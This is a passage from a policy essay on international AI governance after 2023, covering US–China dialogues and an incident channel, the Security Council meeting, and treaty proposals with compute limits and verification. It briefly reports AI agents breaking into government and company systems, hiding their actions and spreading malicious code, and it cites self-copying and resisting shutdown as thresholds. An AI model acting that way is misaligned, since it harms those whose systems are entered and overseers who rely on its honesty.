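For frontier AI, the holdout problem mainly concerns the United States and China. Most of the computing power in large AI clusters is in these two countries, so a global agreement would achieve little if either refused to join. They have agreed to talk, to warn each other of serious AI incidents and to keep people involved in some military decisions, but neither has accepted a limit on the models its companies may build.

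### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 to begin government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions, which already included a ban on selling China the most advanced AI chips. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not meet again in this format before Biden left office.

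The two governments cooperated more easily at the UN that year. Each co-sponsored the other's nonbinding General Assembly resolution on AI. The American resolution was on safe and trustworthy systems, and the Chinese one was on helping poorer countries build expertise.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already said this about their own arsenals in 2022. The promise probably required little of either leader, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision. The Lima statement does not cover software that detects incoming missiles, which could raise a false alarm and mislead the person who decides. The leaders also provided no way to check compliance. Checking would be hard, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether a program advises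 a commander or in practice decides for him.

### The Washington summit of September 2026

Under President Trump, AI returned to the agenda through economic diplomacy. Officials discussed it during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that the New York talks covered sharing information about risks and giving early warning of threats. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on setting up a channel for such warnings.

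Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards both governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly the same apart from one term:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
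| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The White House said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese text kept the ordinary term for AI. The difference is harmless as long as both terms mean AI in general, but it could cause trouble if one government later argued that a break-in by an ordinary AI agent was not a "super intelligence" incident and did not need reporting.

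Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

China's foreign ministry said the two sides had also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). This result of the visit got less attention but may matter as much for preventing war.

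### What happened in November

In a New York speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the September agreement had mentioned neither subject.

Trump and Xi discussed AI at their third meeting of the year, in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they were both very interested in superintelligence but had not discussed a definition. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's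 *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The leaders did hold the November exchange. It is less clear whether officials also held a working session of the dialogue, since the governments had not announced a separate date for one two days before the summit. It is hard to count a guardrail as a result when nobody has described it. The military principle is broader than the Lima statement because it covers more than nuclear weapons. It is also weaker, because a person can be "involved" in a decision without having much control over it, for example when they have ten seconds to approve a target chosen by software.

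The United States also tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the summit. China had objected to such restrictions in Geneva two and a half years earlier, and the United States still refuses to drop them. Washington sees them as a way to slow a rival without its consent. But they may also make it harder to get China to agree to limits on AI, because China can present any proposed limit as another attempt to hold it back.

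### The channel and the 1963 hotline

Some commentators have likened the AI channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, which was actually a teleprinter. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct link the following June. They chose text because a leader could misunderstand a voice on the telephone. Each government promised to keep its end working at all times and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government.

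| | Moscow–Washington hotline | US–China AI channel |
|---|---|---|
| Users | The two heads of government | Not announced |
| Staffing | Operators on duty day and night | Not announced |
| Events to report | None at first; certain nuclear accidents from 1971 | "Serious" incidents, with no public definition |
| Who learns of an event first | Usually the government | Often a private company |

The hotline proved useful in the Six-Day War of 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the American planes heading there were going to help the ship, so the Soviet leadership did not have to guess whether the United States was joining the war.

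An AI channel could prevent a similar mistake. In June 2026, during internal training and testing, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. If it had entered a Chinese ministry's computers instead, investigators in Beijing might have traced the intrusion to the United States and mistaken it for an attack by the American government. Washington could use the channel to explain promptly what had happened, describe how to recognise the model's activity and confirm that the company had stopped it.

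Beijing would still have to believe the message, since a government that really had ordered an attack might send the same one. Technical evidence such as activity logs could help. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, suggested that the two sides start by exchanging limited, non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hinder even this. The same article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond.

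The lack of a threshold matters more for AI than it did for nuclear weapons. An unexplained nuclear explosion is rare and obvious, whereas computer intrusions happen every day. If the threshold is too low, important warnings will get lost among trivial ones. If each government sets its own, it can leave out whatever embarrasses it. The United States and the Soviet Union took eight years to add a reporting duty to their hotline, promising in 1971 to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war.

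A channel also carries only what someone knows and is willing to share. The agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hide some of their actions, and a company worried about its reputation might keep quiet about a failure. A government might stay silent too, to avoid revealing to a rival what its country's most advanced models can do. And the other side has to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want Washington and Beijing to develop a habit of talking before an emergency.

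A hotline leaves the dangerous technology in place even if it works perfectly. The Soviet stockpile grew from roughly 4,000 nuclear warheads in 1963, when the Moscow-Washington hotline was set up, to about 40,000 in 1986. The AI channel likewise does not require anyone to slow down, add a safeguard or open a laboratory to inspectors. It reduces the risk that an AI accident will start a conflict between two nuclear powers, and so helps prevent existential catastrophe. If people permanently lost control of a powerful system, the two governments could at best use the channel to tell each other what had happened.

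### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

On the day Xi's visit to Washington began, the UN Security Council met in New York to discuss frontier AI. Britain had called the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States had called the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The 2026 meeting was the first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of control.

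France called the meeting while holding the Council's rotating presidency. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, gave his reasons a month later in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026). He pointed to the Hugging Face break-in and to other incidents in which versions of Anthropic's Claude, supposedly cut off from the internet, entered a company's systems and tried to distribute malicious code under false identities. Both developers had promised to make their models more secure. Barrot thought it naive to assume that governments had heard about every such incident, and invited the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face to answer questions.

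France also needed a legal reason, because the Council deals with international peace and security, not technology in general. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued that AI gives more people access to cyber, biological and chemical expertise that can be used for harm. This argument is reasonable, because the Council has acted on the spread of dangerous abilities before. In 2004 it ordered every state to keep weapons of mass destruction out of terrorists' hands.

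Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also said that rapid progress was no reason to pause, as 谭 reported. Washington will exchange warnings with Beijing and compare testing methods with its allies, because it can stop doing either whenever it likes. But it rejects arrangements that would give an international body a say over American developers.

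China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took the opposite position. In Xinhua's Chinese-language summary of his speech, he called for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and for states to agree soon on a global framework with broad support. He wanted developing countries to have a stronger voice and humans to keep the final decision in military uses. He promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new body based in Shanghai. Fu condemned exclusive "small circles" in technology and pressure on countries to choose sides, probably with American export controls in mind. He also defended each country's right to choose its own AI products.

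China has so far given up little by supporting global governance. Fu's proposals would give Beijing allies among developing countries and a forum in which to criticise American restrictions, but the summary contains no offer to let foreign inspectors examine Chinese models. It would still be wrong to dismiss China's position, because a government that has publicly asked for a global framework would find it awkward to reject a fair one. The United States has not yet tested this.

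Among the other permanent members of the Security Council, Britain called for transparency from AI companies, and Russia said that each state should decide on its own controls. Any of the five permanent members can veto a binding resolution, so the Council is unlikely to adopt one on frontier AI while the United States and Russia hold these views.

The invited speakers made narrower suggestions. Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting system, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with agreements every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed ways for states to test frontier models and verify compliance. Two days later, Trump and Xi set up their incident channel without publishing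 a definition of an incident or a way to verify compliance.

### Can two powers build the core of a wider system?

Two governments can agree more easily than 193, and some recent evidence supports starting with the United States and China. In June 2013, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed to work together on reducing hydrofluorocarbons, and three years later the members of the Montreal Protocol adopted the Kigali amendment to reduce them. The two leaders announced climate targets together in November 2014, a year before the Paris climate agreement. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also grew out of identical drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union submitted in 1967.

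In all three cases, the two powers had agreed on something substantial that other countries could then join. The AI channel has not yet produced anything comparable. Agreements that begin between two countries are also fragile. The United States has since left the Paris agreement twice, and American and Chinese officials negotiate about AI alongside tariffs, coal and rare earths, so a trade dispute could interrupt the warnings when relations are at their worst.

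Other countries have good reason to feel exposed. Australia learned from June's intrusion that an American model can get into a government's systems on the other side of the world, yet the US–China channel creates no announced duty to warn Australia. According to the Center on International Cooperation, AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches at the General Assembly's 2026 debate, up from five in 2022. Most of those speakers represent countries outside the bilateral talks. The two powers might use a future deal to protect their lead, as India accused the five recognised nuclear states of doing through the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

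Smaller countries still have leverage. Advanced AI chips depend on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines, and the EU can set conditions for selling models in its large market. They could use this leverage to demand a place in the warning system, but they could not replace the United States or China. An agreement without those two would leave most frontier development untouched, so any effective limit requires a deal between them, even if other states object to how they reach it.

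Warnings would be easier to extend to other countries than limits, because they are less of a burden and do not require a state to give up a technology. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had noticed the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires a state to notify any country that a nuclear accident may affect, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all joined. A similar duty for AI would have covered the Australian intrusion if OpenAI had told its own government about it.

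## Proposals for an AI treaty or international agency

The first binding international treaty on AI is about human rights and has little to do with loss of control. The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Governments that join must keep the design, use and retirement of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess and reduce the risks to all three, let people challenge decisions that seriously affect them, and consider whether to ban particular uses. Each government chooses its own methods and reports on them to the others.

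The exemptions leave out much of what matters for existential risk:

- National defence is entirely outside the convention.
- A government need not apply it to AI activities that protect its national security.
- Research on systems that are not yet available for use is exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

A test in which an AI agent broke into a foreign health service might come under the exception for harmful testing. But the convention doesn't limit what a company may build or give anyone the right to inspect a laboratory. Governments can also decide how far it applies to the private sector. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles directly to companies, while Ukraine promised only "other appropriate measures", according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.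 The EU will rely on its AI Act.

By October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada, but only the EU had ratified it, in May. It takes effect about three months after the fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must come from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count toward those three. The convention is not yet binding on anyone, and China can join only after it takes effect.

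### What a new body could do

Proposals for a stronger institution differ mainly in whether it would inspect, set standards, run research or enforce a ban.

The best-known model for inspection is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). OpenAI's leaders suggested in May 2023 that superintelligence would eventually need something similar, and António Guterres soon supported the idea, as *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) notes. Such an agency would send inspectors to data centres and laboratories to check that developers stayed within agreed limits.

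A standards body would write common tests and safety rules and leave national authorities to apply them. The UN's aviation agency works roughly this way. It audits national regulators, and a country can turn away airlines from a state whose oversight falls short. Robert Trager, a governance researcher at Oxford, and colleagues proposed a version for AI in 2023. Their organisation would certify whole countries, and members would refuse to import AI products from uncertified countries or sell them specialised chips. These restrictions would give outsiders a reason to join, much as the ozone treaty's trade limits did, if members controlled enough of the market.

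Supporters of a "CERN for AI" want governments to do research together. Twelve European countries founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in the 1950s, when few of them could have afforded its machines alone. A modest AI equivalent would study safety and publish its findings, and no reluctant state could stop it. A more radical version, which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023, would make a multinational consortium the only organisation allowed to develop advanced AI, so every other company and government would have to stop. CERN sets little precedent for such a ban, because companies were not competing to build bigger accelerators.

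Some proposals are mainly bans. The 2023 draft treaty for a compute cap would have imposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, using principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. In September 2026, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, made a narrower proposal in *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). He urged every country to halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He also called for licensing, criminal liability for executives and the exclusion of unsafe companies from national markets. Governments could begin all this without waiting for a treaty, but a developer could continue in a country that did not take part.

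### China's organisation in Shanghai

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. Iran, Vietnam, Georgia and five others signed at the end of the month. By November the organisation had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement. The organisation is still being set up.

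Its first priority is to help developing countries use AI, through training, joint research and technical cooperation. It will also match countries that need technology with those that can supply it, encourage open-source software and support the UN's role in governing AI. The RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards among the organisation's functions. None of the published descriptions mentions inspections or limits on models. China's state news agency Xinhua reported in July that joining would not unnecessarily constrain a country's AI development.

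Because of that assurance, states give up little by joining, which probably helped the organisation grow quickly. It also means the organisation would do little to restrain a dangerous project in China or anywhere else. Guterres, who attended the signing, said the next day that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The new body gives many countries a seat, but the United States has not joined. Meanwhile, the network of AI safety institutes is developing tests without China, so the world could end up with two sets of standards whose results are hard to compare. Some governments may be able to connect the two groups. Kazakhstan, for example, signed the Shanghai agreement and two months later joined a mostly Western appeal for stronger oversight.

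### What Norway, Finland and Singapore asked for

Norway and Finland led an appeal, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, and published it on 21 September 2026. Its 22 signatories were leaders and ministers from 20 countries, plus the president of the European Commission. The countries included Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and Turkey, but not the United States, China, Britain, France or Japan.

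The signatories of the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) made three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators.
2. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and help countries in every region obtain expertise.
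3. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The third request contains the newest idea, which is that governments would have to meet once testers found that a model had crossed a capability threshold. The threshold might be a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and resist attempts to shut it down. A 1 per cent chance of impact now activates the asteroid network in a similar way. Astronomers in many countries can observe the same asteroid, but a developer may be the only one who knows what an unreleased model can do. The trigger would therefore work only if somebody had a right to test such models or a duty to report on them. A requirement to meet also would not commit governments to any further action.

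The call's signatories asked for mandatory testing of companies, but they accepted no binding duty themselves and asked the UN only to "explore" an institution. Some coverage nonetheless described the call as a demand for binding international oversight. The day after the call, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

On 26 September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that states should explore all options, including "a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards", according to Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. A framework convention sets principles and institutions first and leaves detailed duties to later protocols. Balakrishnan also thought the world might need an institution to set common technical standards, and mentioned the IAEA and the UN's telecommunications agency as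 examples. He wanted every state, including those without advanced models, to have a meaningful stake. President Erdoğan of Turkey called for a common legal framework at the same session.

The record of framework conventions is mixed. The ozone convention soon led to binding limits, but the climate convention has not produced sufficient cuts in emissions. Starting with principles makes it easier for a reluctant power to join, and the convention's regular meetings and scientific advice are useful if attitudes change later. But governments can also agree on principles and go no further. An AI convention would need to take effect before any protocol was ready, or it could stall as the Pandemic Agreement has over its annex.

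Balakrishnan did not ask for a halt to AI development. He thought it was too late for one, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies that already have frontier models.

### A draft agreement to stop before superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, drafted a treaty, article by article. The institute expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. The treaty would stop the development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades, until researchers knew how to make a superintelligence safe.

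The United States and China would lead the coalition as the first members of an Executive Council, which could make new decisions only by consensus. Each could veto the decisions of a technical body that ran the system day to day. Council members would pay the regular budget. This largely avoids free-riding by charging the countries that would control the agreement, but it gives the others little say.

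The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to produce a model. One threshold, 10²⁴, is a 1 followed by 24 zeros.

| Operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Inspectors must approve and monitor the training |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from special exceptions |
| Above 10²³, to retrain a model older than the agreement | Banned |

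Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the ban slightly below the size of some leading open-weight models of 2025, partly because better methods will let developers achieve more with the same number of operations. They added a separate limit on retraining because they estimate that 50 to 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. People have downloaded many of these models, and a treaty couldn't get those copies back.

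Suppose the agreement is in force, Canada has joined, and a Canadian company wants to train a model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations. It has 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about 30 million dollars in 2025. At half their theoretical speed, they would need about two months. The plan is five times over the limit, so Canada must forbid it. The company reduces the model to a tenth of that size, which would take about six days, and applies again:

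1. **Registration.** Canada has already given the technical body the location, type and serial numbers of the chips. Every country had to do this within 120 days for any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, and must update its list every 90 days. If the company wants to bring in more chips, it needs approval and Canada must give 14 days' notice.
2. **Application.** Canada reports the planned training and gives the technical body supervised access to all the code and data.
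3. **Approval.** Inspectors representing the United States and China visit the data centre. They check that the company will use only methods on an approved list, and both countries must agree in writing before it can start.
4. **Training.** Cameras, power meters and people on site help to confirm that the chips are doing what the company declared. The technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and stop the training if the model shows worrying abilities.
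5. **Use.** The company hands over a copy of the finished model on request. It can then run the model on its registered chips, still under monitoring.

The company might try to cheat by hiding some chips. A set of 16 H100s is small enough to escape registration, but would need about a year to train even the smaller model. Linking many such sets would be faster, so the draft counts connected chips as one cluster and restricts research into training across scattered sites. An employee who reported the scheme would be entitled to protection and could seek asylum in another member state. If the United States and China both agreed to a surprise inspection, Canada would have to open the site within 24 hours.

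The company might instead move to a country outside the agreement. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to that country. They could also stop its companies from renting chips over the internet, although the draft does not require this. A country that joined could own and use chips under supervision, so the agreement would use trade to reward members and put pressure on non-members, as the ozone treaty did. If a non-member pursued superintelligence anyway, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other ways of disrupting the project. Those could include sabotage or military force, similar to the preemptive force Bostrom argued for in 2002.

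Scher and colleagues want every country included because they believe a single successful developer could endanger everyone. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, developers elsewhere might catch up in a couple of years.

### How far the IAEA comparison goes

Advanced AI chips share several properties that make uranium and plutonium possible to control. They are expensive and difficult to make, and developers need thousands of them to train a frontier model. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print their finest patterns, and two or three firms make most of the special memory they use. Inspectors could follow new chips from these factories to their buyers, although China is developing its own supply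 chain.

Scher and colleagues think that sites with more than 100,000 H100 chips are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use, and that intelligence services could probably find sites with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The proposed cutoff of 16 chips is far below what satellites are likely to reveal, so authorities would have to rely on sales records, informants and police work.

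Inspectors would need to do more than find the chips, because the same chip can switch within hours from running an old chatbot to training a forbidden model. A nuclear inspector can measure how much plutonium a plant holds, but an inspector in a data centre has to find out what the machines are calculating, preferably without seeing trade secrets or military data. Slower cables between chips could help, because training requires much faster connections than running a finished model does, at least with the methods of 2025. A data centre with such cables could still run models but would be nearly useless for training them. Inspectors could also repeat part of a declared calculation to check the result.

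Software differs more sharply from nuclear material. A thief cannot email eight kilograms of plutonium, but can copy a trained model in full and leave the original in place. Nor does a bomb need less plutonium each year because physicists have published better ideas, whereas the number of operations needed to reach a given level of AI ability has been falling about threefold a year, according to a 2024 study that Scher and colleagues cite. If that continued, the treaty's limits would soon mean much less:

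| Years from now | Operations needed to match a model that takes 10²⁴ today | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 12 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |
| 5 | 4 × 10²¹ | 3 days |

After five years, someone could train a model as capable as today's banned ones without needing permission, using equipment too small to require registration. A single discovery could make this possible sooner. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, may alone have cut the number of operations required by a factor of about seven.

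This is why the draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train. This ban is the hardest part to verify, because a few people with a whiteboard can begin work on a new algorithm. Scher and colleagues reply that the leading companies employ only around 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be essential. Inspectors could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. These measures might slow a large project considerably, but they would be much less reliable against a small group that nobody was monitoring.

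It also assumes that people do the research. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much by themselves, so inspectors could concentrate on the training of new ones. If the rate of improvement cited by the UN's scientific panel has held, leading systems can now complete software tasks roughly five to sixteen times as long as they could then. A treaty negotiated now would probably also have to monitor how existing models are used, which Scher and colleagues expected to be harder and more invasive.

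Better equipment could make a treaty easier to verify. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that chips able to report their own use, and withstand covert tampering by a capable state, would take two to five years to develop, though less secure versions might be ready within months. More than a year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress. Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025) described six layers of verification. Some are built into chips, some use separate devices attached to chips, and others depend on people such as whistleblowers. Several layers are safer than one because a cheat must defeat them all, but some of the technology does not exist yet. Until it does, a strict treaty would need inspectors on site or chips to be switched off.

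A political difference would remain even with better technology. The IAEA mostly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI agreement meant to prevent loss of control would have to apply most strictly to the two leading powers, the United States and China. The arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer precedent on this point. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of each other's former missile factories for up to 13 years.

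### Power, lost benefits and cheating

Critics of such an agreement can object that it concentrates too much power. In the example above, Washington and Beijing decide whether a Canadian company may train a model. Their vetoes protect them from each other but do not protect Canada from both. The two governments would also receive information about chips and researchers around the world, which either could use against rivals or dissidents.

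Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger but think the present course is worse. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They suggest shared control, narrow legal powers and openness as safeguards. The agreement would also fall well short of the world government Caplan feared, because countries would keep their own armies, laws and economies. Still, raising the thresholds again would require both leading powers to agree, so either could prolong the restrictions for reasons unrelated to safety. The treaty would need a better answer to this, perhaps an expiry date that states could extend only by a broad vote, although developers could then wait for the restrictions to expire.

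The lost benefits are harder to estimate. People could keep using current models, and the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. But general-purpose models are also useful in science, and during a pause of several decades some people would die of diseases that better AI might have helped cure. A superintelligence might also help against other existential risks, as Bostrom argued in 2002.

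Whether the sacrifice is worth it depends on how likely disaster is and how much a delay would reduce that chance. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify stopping. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of the AI researchers who responded put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. The UN's scientific panel, however, found no reliable estimate of the probability of a severe loss of control. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million can reasonably reject a long ban, while someone who accepts 10 per cent has a strong case for at least a temporary one, because extinction, unlike a delay, is permanent.

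Many people doubt that anyone could enforce such a treaty. A government might hide a data centre, a few researchers might find a cheaper method, or the United States or China might leave. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement could fail in these ways, but they argue that a cheat would have to conceal many things at once, including chips, electricity use, purchases and staff. This is a good answer for large projects using current methods, but they also insist that not even one superintelligence can be allowed. No arms control system has met that standard, and the IAEA missed Iraq's secret programme for years.

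A less ambitious agreement, meant only to slow the largest training runs or give earlier warning of them, could tolerate more cheating, because one hidden cluster would weaken it without making it pointless. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their full treaty does not exist, and propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. A register of the largest data centres would be a practical early step, since foreign intelligence services probably know where most of them are already.

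## Did coordination come first for AI, and why?

In September 2022, few governments would have discussed a treaty on advanced AI, let alone one as strict as Scher and colleagues later drafted. By November 2023, 28 countries had attended a summit on the dangers of the most capable models. States had already coordinated on other catastrophic hazards, and the treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and ozone are decades older and much stricter. But AI was plausibly the first hazard for which states built new institutions quickly, before any disaster and partly out of fear of extinction or loss of control.

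### What was new about the response to AI

Each part of this claim has a precedent. The UN created its Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946, less than six months after the bombing of Hiroshima, whereas the Bletchley summit came eleven months after the release of ChatGPT. States have also acted before a disaster. In 1967 they banned nuclear weapons in orbit, although no country had stationed any there, and they signed the first ozone treaty two months before British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole. Fear of annihilation influenced nuclear diplomacy throughout the Cold War.

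No earlier case clearly combines all three. The 1946 commission followed the destruction of two cities. The ozone negotiators worried about skin cancer and damaged crops, not extinction, and signed their treaty eleven years after scientists warned of the danger.

The claim still needs two qualifications. First, AI had already harmed people by 2023. Crooked Timber (2023) pointed to people who had lost state benefits because of errors and refugees who had been denied asylum because their testimony was mistranslated. But no AI system had caused mass deaths, and the Hugging Face incident came more than two years after Bletchley. Second, the summits, testing institutes and scientific panel that states set up are weak, since none of them can stop a developer from releasing a model.

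It is harder to show that fear of extinction was part of the cause, because several other things happened at about the same time, and each could have produced some of the same institutions.

### From five delegations to 128

Every September, national leaders and ministers address the UN General Assembly in its General Debate, on whatever subjects they choose. Khalilur Rahman, the Assembly's president, said at the close of the 2026 debate that 128 delegations had raised AI, according to Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026). That is about two thirds of the 194 speakers. Four years earlier, five delegations had raised it. More delegations discussed AI in 2026 than climate change or human rights.

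These figures measure attention to AI, not fear of extinction. A mention can be one sentence, and many speakers were concerned with who would have access to AI or be accountable for it. The timing of the two debates also sharpens the contrast between them. The 2022 debate ended two months before ChatGPT appeared. The 2026 debate opened ten days after the heads of the leading AI companies had called for a slowdown, and one day after the UN's scientific panel published its brief on the Hugging Face incident, so some of the increase may reflect one unusually eventful month. Other hazards also remained on the programme, with the Assembly holding special meetings on pandemics and rising seas during the same debate, as Shang (2026) reports in *第81届联合国大会一般性辩论闭幕*.

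In *When Politicians Talk AI* (2025), Suter, Ma and colleagues used automated text analysis and close reading to study debates from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, Singapore's parliament and the Swiss Federal Assembly. Attention to AI rose considerably in all four, with ethics and regulation gaining most after ChatGPT's release.

Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer found much less change in the stories that members of the European Parliament told about AI between 2020 and 2024. *How the European Parliament discussed AI* (2026), published by CAIS, a German internet research centre, reports that ChatGPT had little effect on those stories. Members kept describing AI as something that coordinated regulation could govern. The two findings are compatible, because politicians can talk about a subject more often without changing their minds about it. The Parliament had been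 working on the AI Act since 2021, so many members probably had settled views by the time ChatGPT appeared.

In Sweden, academics seem to have led the debate while politicians stayed fairly quiet. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) reached this preliminary conclusion by classifying newspaper opinion pieces by whether they stressed near-term risks, long-term or existential risks, or none. Professors are natural contributors to opinion pages, so this method may exaggerate their lead. Still, the finding suggests that at least some politicians picked up the alarm from people outside party politics.

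### What ChatGPT explains

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for something sudden and visible that moves a problem up the agenda. *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing* (2024) applies it to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. If a visible jump in ability was the main cause, governments should have started paying attention soon after November 2022, and to many aspects of AI. The order of events fits fairly well:

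| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | UNESCO's members adopt a recommendation on the ethics of AI |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| April 2023 | Britain announces its AI taskforce |
| 20 May 2023 | G7 leaders call for talks on generative AI, the "Hiroshima process" |
| 24 May 2023 | Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May 2023 | Scientists and company heads publish a statement on extinction |
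| 7 June 2023 | Sunak announces an AI safety summit |
| 1–2 November 2023 | The Bletchley summit takes place |

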